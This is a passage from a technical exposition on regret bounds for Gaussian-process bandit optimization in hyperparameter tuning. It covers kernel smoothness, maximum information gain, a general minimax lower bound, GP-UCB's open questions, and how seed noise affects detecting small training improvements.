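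UCB-Meta uses no kernel, yet it is also optimal for Matérn functions, up to logarithmic factors. *Adaptation to Misspecified Kernel Regularity in Kernelised Bandits* (2023) proves this for one-dimensional inputs and half-integer ν, using the functions' Hölder smoothness of ν. Lee and Javidi (2025), in *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization*, point out that the argument works for every positive ν.

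Singh (2020), in *Continuum-Armed Bandits*, explains why ν is the relevant measure of smoothness. Hölder smoothness depends on the roughest part of a function. Besov smoothness, a broader notion, measures roughness accumulated over the whole box, with a parameter p that sets how much weight the roughest parts get. The functions with finite Matérn norm form a Besov space with smoothness ν + d/2 and p = 2. Singh proved that the best possible regret over a Besov space is the same as over the smallest Hölder space that contains it, whose smoothness is lower by d/p. For the Matérn kernel, d/p is d/2, so the Hölder space has smoothness ν.

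The proof uses wavelets, which are small localized waves of width 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, to hide the peak. The box holds 2^(dj) non-overlapping wavelets of width 2^(−j), and the norm limits their height to order 2^(−jν). When this maximum height is ε, the box holds on the order of (1/ε)^(d/ν) wavelets, the same count as with bumps.

The extra d/2 orders of smoothness do help with a different task, predicting f well on average over the box. The standard rate for the average error is T^(−t/(2t+d)), with t = ν + d/2. With ν = 5/2 and 14 inputs, ten times the data shrinks that error by a factor of 1.9, compared with 1.35 for the regret. A model that predicts most configurations accurately may still miss the best one, because one narrow peak barely affects an average over the whole box.

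Singh also concludes that, for simple regret, a searcher can reach the optimal rate by sampling configurations at random, fitting a regression to the scores and reporting the maximum of the fit. Under smoothness alone, then, choosing each trial based on earlier ones does not improve the worst-case rate. Under the stronger assumption that f is convex (for a loss), the number of trials needed grows only polynomially with d, though Singh warns that this assumption may be too strong for many black-box problems.

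### How the kernel's spectrum sets the rate

Lee and Javidi trace the rates for several kernels to how fast the kernel's Fourier transform S(ω) decays at high frequencies. The decay matters because the squared norm weights each frequency ω by 1/S(ω). If S falls as |ω|^(−(β+d)), a bump of height ε and width w has a squared norm of order ε²w^(−β). When the norm is at most B, the number of separate places where the bump could be is then of order (B/ε)^(2d/β). The kernel acts like a Matérn kernel with ν = β/2.

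The same analysis has been applied to two further families of kernels. The γ-exponential kernel is exp(−(r/ℓ)^γ), with γ between 0 and 2. Piecewise-polynomial kernels are exactly zero beyond a certain distance, so a trial of one configuration gives no information about distant ones, and a whole number q sets their smoothness. The table shows how much the required number of trials grows when the shortfall is halved, with 5 inputs. The squared-exponential (SE) entry is for B/ε rising from 500 to 1,000.

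| Kernel | Decay of the spectrum | Equivalent ν | Example | Cost of halving ε, d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn | power 2ν + d | ν | ν = 5/2 | 16 |
| Piecewise-polynomial | power 2q + 1 + d | q + 1/2 | q = 2 | 16 |
| γ-exponential | power γ + d | γ/2 | γ = 1.9 | 154 |
| SE | faster than any power | no finite value | – | 5.2 |

The piecewise-polynomial kernel with q = 2 has the same exponent as the Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, although only the first is exactly zero at long range. The exponent depends on how the kernel behaves at very short distances, which determines how narrow a peak can be.

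The γ-exponential kernel is a sharper example. At γ = 2 it is an SE kernel, and at γ = 1.9 its value never differs from the SE kernel's by more than 0.014. Yet at γ = 1.9 the equivalent smoothness is 0.95, and with 14 inputs, halving the shortfall eventually multiplies the bound by about 109,000, against 8.4 for the SE kernel at the values used above. Two kernels this similar can't differ so much in difficulty at a coarse target. The difference appears only when ε is small enough for the far ends of their spectra to matter, and it may never be possible to tell from tuning data which kernel describes the loss surface better.

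Some kernels have spectra that fall as exp(−|ω|^a), which is faster than a power law but slower than the SE kernel's spectrum when a is below 2. *Maximum effective dimension and information gain* gives rates, exact up to constants, for the number of independent directions of variation that T noisy trials can resolve. For the Matérn kernel, this number is T^(d/(2ν+d)), which is of the same order as the number of hiding places when T is at the lower bound. For a up to 1, it is (log T)^(d/a), and for a above 1, which includes the SE kernel, it grows slightly more slowly than (log T)^d. With a = 1/2 and 20 inputs, the rate is (log T)^40, so a kernel can leave a very large space to search even if all its functions are infinitely smooth.

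### What the exponents cannot predict

The formulas describe growth, and the hidden constants can outweigh it. A bump with a Gaussian shape,

g(x) = 2ε · 2^(−4|x|²/w²),

shows by how much, because its Matérn norm is easy to compute. It has height 2ε and falls to ε at a distance of w/2. Take ν = 5/2, 14 inputs and B/ε = 500. The narrowest such bump that the norm permits has a width of about 0.16ℓ, where ℓ is the length-scale. Counting whole bumps along each axis gives:

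| Length-scale ℓ | Bumps per axis | Hiding places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 78 billion |
| 2 | 3 | 4.8 million |
| 3 | 2 | 16,384 |

The expression (B/ε)^(d/ν) gives 1.3 quadrillion in all three cases because it omits the length-scale. The width of the bump is proportional to ℓ, so the number of places it could be is proportional to ℓ^(−d). With 20 inputs, a 25% error in the length-scale changes this number by a factor of about 87.

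Each entry in the first table compares two targets for the same number of inputs. Because the constants also depend on d, dividing the entry for 14 inputs by the entry for 5 does not give the relative number of trials the two searches need.

Iwazaki states that the theorems hold only when ε/B is below a threshold that also depends on the number of inputs and the length-scale. The smooth formula estimates the number of places poorly when only two bumps fit along each axis. In the last row of the table above, fitting a third bump along each axis requires lowering the peak by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the number of places from 16,384 to 4.8 million.

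A search with 300 trials usually covers the space only coarsely. On a regular grid, 300 trials allow about 17 values per axis for 2 inputs, 3 for 5 inputs and 1.5 for 14. With 14 inputs, trying every combination of two values per input would take 16,384 trials. The exponent describes how quickly the number of trials needed for a worst-case guarantee grows as the target tightens. Predicting how many trials a particular search needs would also require the length-scale and norm of its loss surface, and some evidence that the surface is nearly as hard to search as a flat one with a single peak.

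## A general bound and how close methods come to it

The proof with hidden peaks starts from the Fourier transform of one particular kernel, so each new kernel needs a new calculation. For the squared exponential (SE) kernel, the resulting bound was too low. In October 2026 Ma and Scarlett proved a lower bound that holds for almost any kernel. Their proof counts the independent directions in which the objective can vary by more than the noise can hide, rather than the possible locations of a peak. Several known methods come within a logarithmic factor of the new bound, so no future search rule can improve much on the growth rates of their worst-case regret.

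### What T trials can reveal

The maximum information gain γ_T measures the most that T noisy trials can reveal about the objective. Ma and Scarlett define it as

γ_T = ½ max log det(I + (B²/σ²) K),

where K is the T × T matrix of kernel values between the tried configurations, and the maximum runs over every choice of T configurations. If f were a random draw from a GP with kernel B²k, the expression after "max", halved, would be the mutual information between f and the scores, that is, the amount by which the scores reduce the uncertainty about f.

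If we again use the SE kernel on the learning rate, with a length-scale of one factor of ten, B = 1 and σ = 0.1, the first trial yields 2.31 units of information at any learning rate. A second trial adds only 0.34 at the same learning rate, but 2.08 at one a factor of ten away. The most informative set of trials is therefore spread out, and γ_T grows quickly only if the space has room for many weakly related configurations. γ_T depends on the kernel, the search space and the ratio B/σ, but not on f or the search method.

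The spectral effective dimension d_T is a count of directions. Suppose the searcher divides T trials among a finite list of configurations and gives configuration x a share p(x) of them. The matrix with entries √(p(x)p(x′)) · k(x, x′) has eigenvectors, which are independent patterns of variation across the list, and eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, which measure how much variation each pattern carries. When k(x, x) = 1, the eigenvalues add up to 1. Comparing each of them with the noise threshold ρ = σ²/(B²T) gives

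d_T = λ₁/(λ₁ + ρ) + λ₂/(λ₂ + ρ) + …

An eigenvalue far above ρ adds almost 1 to this sum, and one far below ρ adds almost nothing. The shares p maximize the sum of log(1 + λ_j/ρ), and statisticians call such a choice of shares a (regularized) D-optimal design.

Suppose that σ = 0.3B and that each eigenvalue is a tenth of the one before. For simplicity, let the eigenvalues stay the same as T grows:

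| Eigenvalue | Contribution at T = 100 (ρ = 0.0009) | Contribution at T = 10,000 (ρ = 0.000009) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 0.09 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 0.009 | 0.909 | 0.999 |
| 0.0009 | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| 0.00009 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| 0.000009 | 0.010 | 0.500 |
| all smaller ones | 0.001 | 0.102 |
| d_T | 3.5 | 5.5 |

Running a hundred times as many trials resolves only two more directions. If the eigenvalues instead fell as 1/j², as they do for a rough function of one input, the same increase would multiply d_T by about ten.

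For the eigenvalues in the table, the information gain rises from 7.4 to 17.7, much faster than d_T. Once a direction is resolved, it adds nothing more to d_T, but further trials still measure it more precisely, which increases the information gain.

### The theorem

Write R*_T for the minimax cumulative regret, the smallest worst-case expected regret that any method can achieve over all functions with RKHS norm at most B. For a finite set of configurations, Ma and Scarlett prove that

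R*_T ≥ min(1, Δ_k) · (σ/16) · √(T d_T).

Here Δ_k is the greatest kernel distance between any two configurations. When k(x, x) = 1, this is the largest value of √(2 − 2k(x, x′)), so the factor min(1, Δ_k) equals 1 whenever some pair of configurations has a kernel value of ½ or less.

For a continuous search space, the bound in terms of γ_T is

R*_T ≥ min(1, 2Δ_k) · (√2 σ/32) · √(T γ_T / (1 + log(1 + B²T/σ²))),

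which is of order √(Tγ_T/log T). The space must be closed and bounded, and the kernel must be continuous, not constant, and at most 1 when a configuration is paired with itself. The theorem does not require the kernel to depend only on the distance between configurations, or to have any particular smoothness. The same regret also occurs with probability at least 1/4 on some fixed function, so the average does not come from a few disastrous searches.

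A searcher who faces d_T unrelated options also has regret σ√(T d_T), up to constant factors. Smoothness helps the searcher only by reducing the number of directions that matter.

### Hard functions from the best design

The proof starts from the optimal shares p. Suppose a searcher divides T trials according to them, with fractions of a trial allowed. Under a GP with kernel B²k, the remaining uncertainty is nowhere greater than

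s* = σ√(d_T/T),

and it equals s* at every configuration with a positive share. The same standard error would result from giving T/d_T trials to each of d_T unrelated options.

Each configuration z with a positive share now gets one hard function f_z. Its value at x is the covariance that the GP still assigns to x and z after those T trials, divided by 4s*. It is highest at z, where it equals s*/4, and its RKHS norm is at most B/4. The kernel and the design determine the shape of f_z, whereas the earlier proof had to construct a bump and check its norm. Each f_z represents variation that remains uncertain even after the best-planned trials.

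Draw z at random with probabilities p, and run any method on the zero function, so that its choices are independent of z. At every configuration x, two averages over z are small:

- the squared height of f_z(x) averages at most σ²/(16T), which is the squared peak height divided by d_T;
- the height itself averages at most σ/(4√T), which is the peak height divided by √d_T.

The first average limits what the searcher can learn. The KL divergence from one trial is the squared height divided by 2σ², so T trials give at most T × (σ²/(16T)) / (2σ²) = 1/32. By Pinsker's inequality, switching from the zero function to f_z then changes the probability of any event by at most √(1/64) = 1/8.

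The second average bounds the regret when the choices that the method makes on the zero function are scored against f_z. When d_T is at least 4, the average height at a tried configuration is at most half the peak, so each trial falls short of the peak by at least s*/8 on average, and all T trials by at least Ts*/8. Total regret is at most Ts*/2, because f_z stays between −s*/4 and s*/4. Running the method on f_z can therefore lower its expected regret by at most an eighth of Ts*/2, or Ts*/16. The expected regret is then still at least Ts*/16, which equals (σ/16)√(T d_T).

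Kim and colleagues measured seed noise of σ = 0.0082. With this noise, 400 trials and d_T = 16, the peaks are 0.00041 high and the cumulative regret is at least 0.041. That bound averages about 0.0001 per trial, an eightieth of the seed noise.

If d_T is below 4, Ma and Scarlett use two functions, g and −g, where g differs most between the two least related configurations. The factor Δ_k comes from this case. For a continuous space, they select a finite set of configurations such that every other configuration is closely related to one in the set, and repeat the argument with slightly worse constants.

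Their theorem concerns cumulative regret, but the same steps work for the single configuration that the searcher reports at the end. For a finite set with d_T at least 4, the expected simple regret is at least (σ/16)√(d_T/T), so reaching a shortfall of ε takes at least

T ≥ σ² d_T / (256 ε²)

trials. This has the same form as the earlier bound, with d_T as the number of places.

Ma and Scarlett disclose that their main bound emerged from interactions they led with an AI agent, and that later exchanges with it greatly simplified the proof. They also used the agent to help derive γ_T for one technically difficult kernel and to search the literature for stronger upper bounds. They checked every AI-assisted proof line by line.

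### When the logarithm can go

Replacing d_T with γ_T introduces the logarithm. If an eigenvalue is w times the noise threshold, the corresponding direction adds w/(1 + w) to d_T but ½ log(1 + w) to the information gain. Since w is at most B²T/σ², γ_T can exceed d_T by a factor of order log T.

No proof can always avoid this loss, as an example with ten unrelated configurations, B = 1 and σ = 0.1 shows. However many trials the searcher runs, d_T never exceeds 10. The information gain is 5 log(1 + 10T), which keeps growing because further trials measure the same ten values more precisely. It is 46 after 1,000 trials and 81 after a million. For K options, MOSS, a bandit method that Audibert and Bubeck introduced in 2009, has a regret of at most 39σ√(KT) + 2BK. With K = 10, the regret therefore grows no faster than √T, so a lower bound of order √(Tγ_T), which grows as √(T log T), would be false.

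The logarithm disappears if the information available from additional trials keeps growing fast enough. Ma and Scarlett require that, for some fixed whole number L, the most information T/L trials can provide is always at most a fixed fraction, below 1, of the most T trials can provide. With a Matérn kernel, ν = 5/2 and 5 inputs, γ_T grows as √T, so a quarter of the trials can provide about half of the information and the condition holds. Under the SE kernel, γ_T grows so slowly that the fraction approaches 1, and the condition fails. A bound without the logarithm might still be true for the SE kernel, but it would need a different proof.

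To use this condition, the proof starts with the most informative set of T trials and repeatedly removes the least informative one. When t trials remain, the next one removed contributes at most (1 + B²/σ²)d_T/t to the information. Summing these bounds from t = T/L to T gives d_T times a factor that depends on L but not on T, so d_T must be at least a constant fraction of γ_T.

The constant in the version without the logarithm can be very poor, however. With B = 1, σ = 0.0082 and 300 trials, the term 1 + B²/σ² alone weakens that bound by a factor of more than 120, while the logarithm weakens the other version by a factor of about 4. The version with the logarithm is therefore stronger for searches of this size.

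### Rates for particular kernels

Applying the theorem to a kernel requires knowing how fast its γ_T grows. When Srinivas and colleagues introduced γ_T, they bounded it for the Matérn kernel by a power of T with exponent d(d+1)/(2ν + d(d+1)), up to logarithmic factors. For ν = 5/2 and d = 5 inputs, that exponent is 0.86, while the correct one is 0.5.

Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny reached the correct exponent in 2021 by assuming that the kernel's eigenfunctions are uniformly bounded. According to *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, nobody has verified this assumption for the Matérn or SE kernel on a box, and the source the 2021 paper cites for it concerns a different operator's eigenfunctions. Other researchers have found smooth kernels that violate the assumption. A later proof by Iwazaki does not need it but has an extra logarithmic factor for the Matérn kernel.

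*Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, which appeared in August 2026, settles both rates up to constants. For the Matérn kernel the calculation starts with a grid of M steps along each input. A function with norm at most 1 that is zero at every grid point cannot exceed order M^(−ν) anywhere else, the same relation between width and height as for the bumps. The grid values account for about M^d directions. With B and σ fixed, everything that the grid misses adds at most order T·M^(−2ν) to the effective dimension. The total,

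M^d + T·M^(−2ν),

is smallest when M is about T^(1/(2ν+d)), and it is then of order T^(d/(2ν+d)). For the SE kernel, a polynomial approximation replaces the grid and leaves out far less, so M only has to grow as log T/log log T. For both kernels, the paper also constructs sets of trials that do resolve this many directions, up to a constant factor.

The information gain equals an integral of the effective dimension over all noise levels above the actual one. For the Matérn kernel, the two quantities grow at the same rate. For the SE kernel, most resolved directions lie far above the noise, and the information gain exceeds the effective dimension by a factor of order log T.

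Ma and Scarlett combine these rates with their theorem and with the best upper bounds they could find or prove. All entries apply to the box [0, 1]^d and omit constants:

| Kernel | Information gain γ_T | Upper bound on minimax regret | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn, ν < 2 | T^(d/(2ν+d)) | √(Tγ_T) | √(Tγ_T) |
| Matérn, ν ≥ 2 | T^(d/(2ν+d)) | √(Tγ_T log T) | √(Tγ_T) |
| γ-exponential, γ < 2 | T^(d/(γ+d)) | √(Tγ_T) | √(Tγ_T) |
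| SE | (log T)^(d+1)/(log log T)^d | √(Tγ_T) | √(Tγ_T/log T) |
| Rational quadratic | (log T)^(d+1) | √(Tγ_T) | √(Tγ_T/log T) |
| Dirichlet, d = 1 | log T | √(Tγ_T) | √(Tγ_T/log T) |

The exponent γ of the γ-exponential kernel is unrelated to γ_T. The rational quadratic kernel is a mixture of SE kernels with different length-scales, and the Dirichlet kernel is a sum of finitely many waves. Neither kernel had a sharp lower bound before.

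For the Matérn kernel, √(Tγ_T) equals T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)), the rate that Scarlett and colleagues obtained in 2017 using bump functions. The regret for ν = 1/2 and ν = 3/2 is now known up to constant factors. For ν = 5/2, a factor of √log T remains, which is about 2.6 at 1,000 trials.

The exact result for ν below 2 comes from a crude method that lays a grid with m steps along each input and runs MOSS on the grid points as if they were unrelated. For such ν, the best grid point falls short of the true optimum by at most order m^(−ν), so the regret is of order √(m^d T) + T·m^(−ν). Setting m to about T^(1/(2ν+d)) balances the two terms and gives the optimal rate. The method uses the kernel only to set the grid spacing. For larger ν, the proof can't bound the shortfall more tightly than about m^(−2), so the resulting regret bound is worse than the optimal rate.

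### How the SE gap closed

For the SE kernel, the 2017 lower bound on cumulative regret was of order √(T(log T)^(d/2)). The best upper bounds were of order √(T(log T)^d), apart from logarithmic factors that do not depend on d. They differ from the lower bound by a factor of (log T)^(d/4), or about 16,000 for 20 inputs and 1,000 trials. The theory could not determine whether the methods were wasteful or the lower bound was weak.

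The lower bound was weak. Iwazaki first showed this with the narrower peak on the surface of a sphere. To build that peak, Iwazaki adds up the sphere's natural waves, called spherical harmonics, with up to N oscillations, aligned so that they all peak at one point. On a circle, the sum is proportional to

1 + 2cos θ + 2cos 2θ + … + 2cos Nθ,

where θ is the angle from that point. The width of the peak is of order 1/N, and the norm bound B limits how large N can be. The proof does not exclude a second high region on the opposite side of the sphere. Iwazaki therefore puts both regions into one cell, which costs only a constant factor.

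The resulting lower bound on cumulative regret is of order √(T(log T/log log T)^d). It did not immediately carry over to a box, the usual domain in tuning problems, because the construction uses an explicit list of the kernel's eigenfunctions, which is hard to obtain for most other domains. Ma and Scarlett's theorem does not need this list. For the SE kernel, dividing the sharp γ_T by log T gives (log T/log log T)^d, so the theorem establishes the same rate on the box. The upper bound now exceeds the lower bound by a factor of only √log T, for any number of inputs.

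These rates describe very long searches. For 20 inputs and 1,000 trials, the factor (log T/log log T)^(d/2) is about 340,000. Even with σ at 1% of B, the formula without its constants exceeds 2,000B, the largest regret that 1,000 trials can produce.

### Methods that reach the bound

The upper bounds build on the calculation for GP-UCB, in which each trial's shortfall is at most 2m·s(x) if the multiplier m is large enough. The squared uncertainties at the tried configurations sum to at most order γ_T, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the uncertainties sum to at most order √(Tγ_T). The cumulative regret is then at most order m√(Tγ_T), and a method matches the lower bound up to logarithms if m grows only logarithmically.

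Under mild conditions, a logarithmic multiplier m is enough when the searcher fixes the configurations without looking at the scores. When each choice depends on earlier scores, the errors don't average out so easily. A searcher who returns to configurations that scored well by luck and abandons those that scored badly by luck will correct the overestimates but not the underestimates. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) gives the standard multiplier for this case, which is of order B + √(γ_T + log(1/δ)) for a failure probability δ when the GP uses the true noise level.

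The methods that match the lower bound up to logarithms limit how far their choices depend on the scores:

- SupKernelUCB, which Valko and colleagues introduced in 2013, was the first to reach √(Tγ_T). It sorts its trials into stages so that the choices within a stage do not depend on that stage's scores.
- Batched elimination, from Li and Scarlett in 2022, chooses a whole batch by uncertainty alone. It then discards every configuration whose optimistic estimate lies below the best pessimistic one.
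- Domain shrinking, from Salgia and colleagues in 2021, repeatedly narrows the search to the regions that could still contain the optimum.
- RIPS, from Camilleri and colleagues in 2021, computes an optimal design for the configurations still in play and estimates their values in a way that limits the influence of extreme scores.

RIPS and the lower bound are closely related because RIPS uses a design that keeps the greatest remaining uncertainty small, and Ma and Scarlett construct their hard functions to lie within the uncertainty that such a design leaves. To apply RIPS to a box, they run it on a grid fine enough that rounding adds at most B/T to the regret of each trial. The guarantee must then hold at all grid points at once, which introduces the factor √log T that remains for the smoother Matérn kernels.

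When only the final configuration matters, as in most tuning, a searcher can use the simpler rule of always trying the most uncertain configuration and ignoring the scores until the end. Vakili and colleagues showed in 2021 that this rule achieves a simple regret of order √(γ_T/T), up to logarithms. This bound agrees with Singh's result for random sampling.

### What remains open for GP-UCB

GP-UCB adjusts its choices after every score, so its standard guarantee uses the larger multiplier and is of order γ_T√T. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 and 2 inputs, this guarantee grows as T^0.79, compared with T^0.64 for the best methods. With 5 or more inputs, the exponent is at least 1, so the guarantee is no better than the trivial limit of 2B per trial.

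GP-UCB may do better than this guarantee. Hu and Simchi-Levi review several partial results. Whitehouse and colleagues proved in 2023 that GP-UCB's regret grows more slowly than T for the whole Matérn family if the searcher assumes a noise level that increases with the planned number of trials. Iwazaki obtained better guarantees for trials without noise and for the Bayesian setting. Wang and Zhang, however, proved lower bounds for GP-UCB under particular choices of the multiplier and the assumed noise. In 2026, Takeno and colleagues reached a nearly optimal rate by modifying the method with data thinning, which keeps the choice of trials separate from the construction of the confidence intervals.

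The most direct repair would be a narrower confidence interval. In 2021 Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi asked whether an interval whose multiplier grows only as a power of log T could be valid even when the searcher chooses points based on earlier scores. In November 2026 Hu and Simchi-Levi proved that such an interval cannot be valid for every kernel.

The counterexample has two inputs, a and b, and the objective is −B·a. The kernel is the sum of a linear kernel in a and a periodic kernel in b. An adversary who knows the objective can work out the noise in every past score. The adversary visits equally spaced values of b in 20 passes and sets each value of a according to the earlier noise. This correlates a with the noise, so the regression attributes part of the noise to a. With probability at least 6/11, the prediction error at one point, fixed in advance, is at least of order (B + √γ_T) times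 the reported uncertainty. The standard multiplier is therefore optimal for this kernel, up to constants. In one version of the example, γ_T grows as √T, so the multiplier must grow as T^(1/4), which is a tenfold increase between 100 trials and a million.

This means the guarantee cannot be repaired with a narrower interval that is valid for every kernel and every way of choosing trials. It does not show that GP-UCB performs badly. GP-UCB does not choose its trials as the adversary does, so an analysis of its actual choices could still give a better bound. Hu and Simchi-Levi leave open whether a Matérn or SE kernel without the added linear part requires such wide intervals.

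## How noise, parallel trials and cheap approximations change the bound

The bounds so far are on the number of trials, and they assume that each trial is a complete training run with a noisy score and that the searcher sees every score before choosing the next configuration. With exact scores, the searcher would need fewer trials, but the number would still grow steeply with the number of inputs. Running trials in parallel makes the search faster but leaves the number of trials almost unchanged. Short training runs reduce the computation a search needs, but they stop helping once their bias is as large as the improvement the searcher hopes to find.

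### Exact scores

Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, proved that without noise the best possible simple regret for a Matérn kernel is of order T^(−ν/d). Reaching a shortfall of ε therefore takes on the order of (B/ε)^(d/ν) trials. Noise multiplies this number, which counts the possible hiding places for the optimum, by a factor of σ²/ε² for checking each one.

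The proof needs no Kullback–Leibler divergence. It starts with 2T non-overlapping bumps in the box and any method run on the flat function. The method's T − 1 trials and final report touch at most T bumps, so at least half remain untouched, and some particular bump is untouched with probability at least 1/2. If that bump is the true objective and the method misses it, every score is exactly zero and the reported configuration falls short by the bump's full height. The expected regret is therefore at least half that height. The norm bound limits the height of 2T separate bumps to order T^(−ν/d).

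A fixed grid already achieves this rate. Every configuration lies within a distance of order T^(−1/d) of a grid point, and a suitable smooth function fitted through the scores has an error of at most order T^(−ν/d) everywhere. Bull considered the grid a poor method in practice because it chooses trials without using the scores, and analysed expected improvement, a popular rule that tries the configuration with the largest expected gain over the best score so far. For ν above 1, Bull could guarantee only T^(−1/d) for the plain rule, but a version that makes a small share of its trials at random comes within logarithmic factors of the optimal rate. *Convergence Rates of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling for Efficient Global Optimization* (2026) proves that Thompson sampling achieves the optimal order. This method draws a random function from the GP, given the scores so far, and tries the configuration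 where that function is highest.

### When total regret stops growing

Li and Scarlett (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Noise-Free Cascaded Kernelized Bandits*, proved a lower bound on cumulative regret of order T^(1−ν/d) when d is larger than ν, and a constant lower bound otherwise. Their theorem, which requires ν to be at least 1, concerns chains of functions in which the searcher also sees the intermediate values. An ordinary search is a chain of length one.

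GP-UCB nearly matches this bound, though its standing under noise is still unsettled. Without noise, the regret of each trial is at most 2B·s(x). Iwazaki proved that, whatever configurations a searcher tries, the uncertainties at those configurations add up to at most order T^(1−ν/d) when d exceeds ν, apart from logarithms. Roughly, the uncertainty at trial t is at most t^(−ν/d). When ν exceeds d, the sum of these terms converges, so the total regret stays below a constant however long the search runs. The same is true of the SE kernel for any number of inputs. At ν = d, the lower bound is a constant, but the upper bound is still of order (log T)².

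With ν = 5/2, the best growth rates, apart from logarithms, are:

| Inputs d | Exact scores | Noisy scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | constant | T^0.64 |
| 5 | T^0.50 | T^0.75 |
| 14 | T^0.82 | T^0.87 |

Iwazaki and Takeno had already come close to these noiseless rates in *Improved Regret Analysis in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2025), using a method that fixes its trials in phases. GP-UCB did better than that method in Iwazaki's simulations with two inputs.

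### What noise adds to the number of trials

The learning-rate example with one hidden peak shows the effect of noise. With exact scores, one trial is enough to check a cell. After T trials in different cells and one final guess, the searcher has covered T + 1 of the M possible locations, so succeeding 95% of the time takes at least 0.95M − 1 trials. The last column repeats the bound for σ = 0.0082.

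| Acceptable shortfall ε | Bumps M | Exact scores, at least | Noisy scores, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.004 | 22 | 20 | 24 |
| 0.002 | 36 | 34 | 156 |
| 0.001 | 57 | 54 | 998 |
| 0.0005 | 91 | 86 | 6,416 |

In the first row, the noisy formula gives the smaller number. But a searcher with exact scores could always add noise to them, so noise can't make the problem easier, and the larger of the two numbers applies in every row. In the lower rows, each halving of ε roughly quadruples the ratio between the two columns.

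Iwazaki and Takeno find the same crossover. Noise stops mattering, up to logarithmic factors, once σ is no larger than order T^(−ν/d), which is also the order of the best noiseless regret. They also allow the noise level to change during the search. Their bound on the remaining uncertainty then depends on the average noise variance over all trials, so a few very noisy runs have a limited effect on it.

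With more inputs, the dimension term soon outweighs the noise. For ν = 5/2, tightening the target multiplies the required number of trials as follows:

| | d = 5, exact | d = 5, noisy | d = 14, exact | d = 14, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving ε | 4 | 16 | 49 | 194 |
| Cutting ε tenfold | 100 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 40 million |

Noise contributes the same factor, 4 or 100, for any number of inputs. At σ = 0.0082 and ε = 0.002, eliminating all the noise would reduce the bound by a factor of about 17, ignoring constants, but would leave the factor (B/ε)^(d/ν) unchanged.

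### How much a score depends on the seed

Kim and colleagues also varied the initial weights and the data order separately for their 300-million-parameter model, with five runs each. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied, compared with 0.0082 when both varied. Fixing one of them therefore removes little of the noise.

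A larger validation set wouldn't remove much of the noise either. In Ajroldi and colleagues' runs with 50-million-parameter models, the limited size of the validation set accounted for a standard deviation of only 0.0006, compared with a total of 0.0027.

Benchmark scores are often less stable than the loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares eight seeds for 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly, even when only the initial weights differed, while perplexity (the exponential of the loss) and scores on the HellaSwag benchmark were relatively stable.

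Repeating large runs just to measure this noise takes a lot of compute. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes instead using the spread of scores over the last few checkpoints (saved states) of a single run.

### Detecting a gain of 0.1%

Suppose an engineer compares two configurations by running each n times. The test should have a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ. The standard formula is

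n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 (σ/δ)².

*Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) provides another measurement to use here. Across five seeds, a model with 5.5 million parameters had a mean perplexity of 13.85 and a standard deviation of 0.046. The other two rows use 3 as a typical loss.

| Runs | Noise σ | Gain of 0.1% | Runs of each configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 300 million parameters | 0.0082 in loss | 0.003 | 118 |
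| Ajroldi and colleagues, 50 million parameters | 0.0027 in loss | 0.003 | 13 |
| *Three-Phase Transformer*, 5.5 million parameters | 0.046 in perplexity | 0.014 | 174 |

The last row needs the most runs because a 0.1% gain in perplexity corresponds to a fall of only 0.001 in the loss. By contrast, *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* reports a standard deviation of only 0.0002 for a model of 1.5 billion parameters at its most stable batch size. With noise that low, one run of each configuration would be enough to detect a fall of 0.003.

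Using the same seed for both configurations can make small differences easier to detect. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether training language models on artificial data first improves them. With three seeds, the ordinary recipe had average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the extra phase added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The gains varied less than the scores, presumably because part of a seed's effect is common to both recipes. At these spreads, detecting a 0.1% gain would take about 340 separate runs of each recipe, but only about 36 pairs with matched seeds. Both estimates are rough because they rest on three seeds. Even with matched seeds, a single pair of runs could have suggested the wrong sign on a grammar benchmark in the same experiment, where the measured effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

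### False improvements

A search picks the best of many configurations rather than comparing two chosen in advance, so it favours lucky runs. Suppose 100 configurations are equally good and the engineer runs each once, with σ = 0.0082. On average, the best score is 2.5 standard deviations better than the true value, an apparent improvement of 0.021 in the loss that is due entirely to noise. At a loss of 3, this is 0.7%. With 10 configurations the apparent improvement is 0.013, and with 1,000 it is 0.027.

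Real differences between configurations reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the true quality of the 100 configurations follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.0041, half that of the noise, the winner appears to be 0.023 better than the average configuration but is really only 0.0046 better. The configuration with the highest true quality is about 0.010 better than average, and the search has probably missed it.

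A lucky record also makes later improvements harder to detect. If the engineer compares every new configuration with a score that noise improved by 0.021, a configuration that is truly 0.003 better than the record holder beats that score in a single run only about 1.6% of the time.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes this kind of mistake in a fine-tuning project. The researchers had run each recipe only once before comparing them. When they repeated the same recipe with different seeds, they found they had been reporting differences too small for their measurements to resolve. The variation between training runs was about twice the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of benchmark questions.

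Rerunning the winner with new seeds gives an unbiased estimate of its quality, because the new scores weren't used to select it. Another remedy is to fit a smooth surface to all the scores and choose its optimum. When Ajroldi and colleagues did this for four seeds, the standard deviation of the chosen batch size fell from 18.5 to 6.6. The GP prediction μ(x) has a similar effect because it combines each score with those of neighbouring configurations. Both remedies need enough trials in total, so they don't avoid the factor σ²/ε² in the bound.

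### Searching in a few rounds

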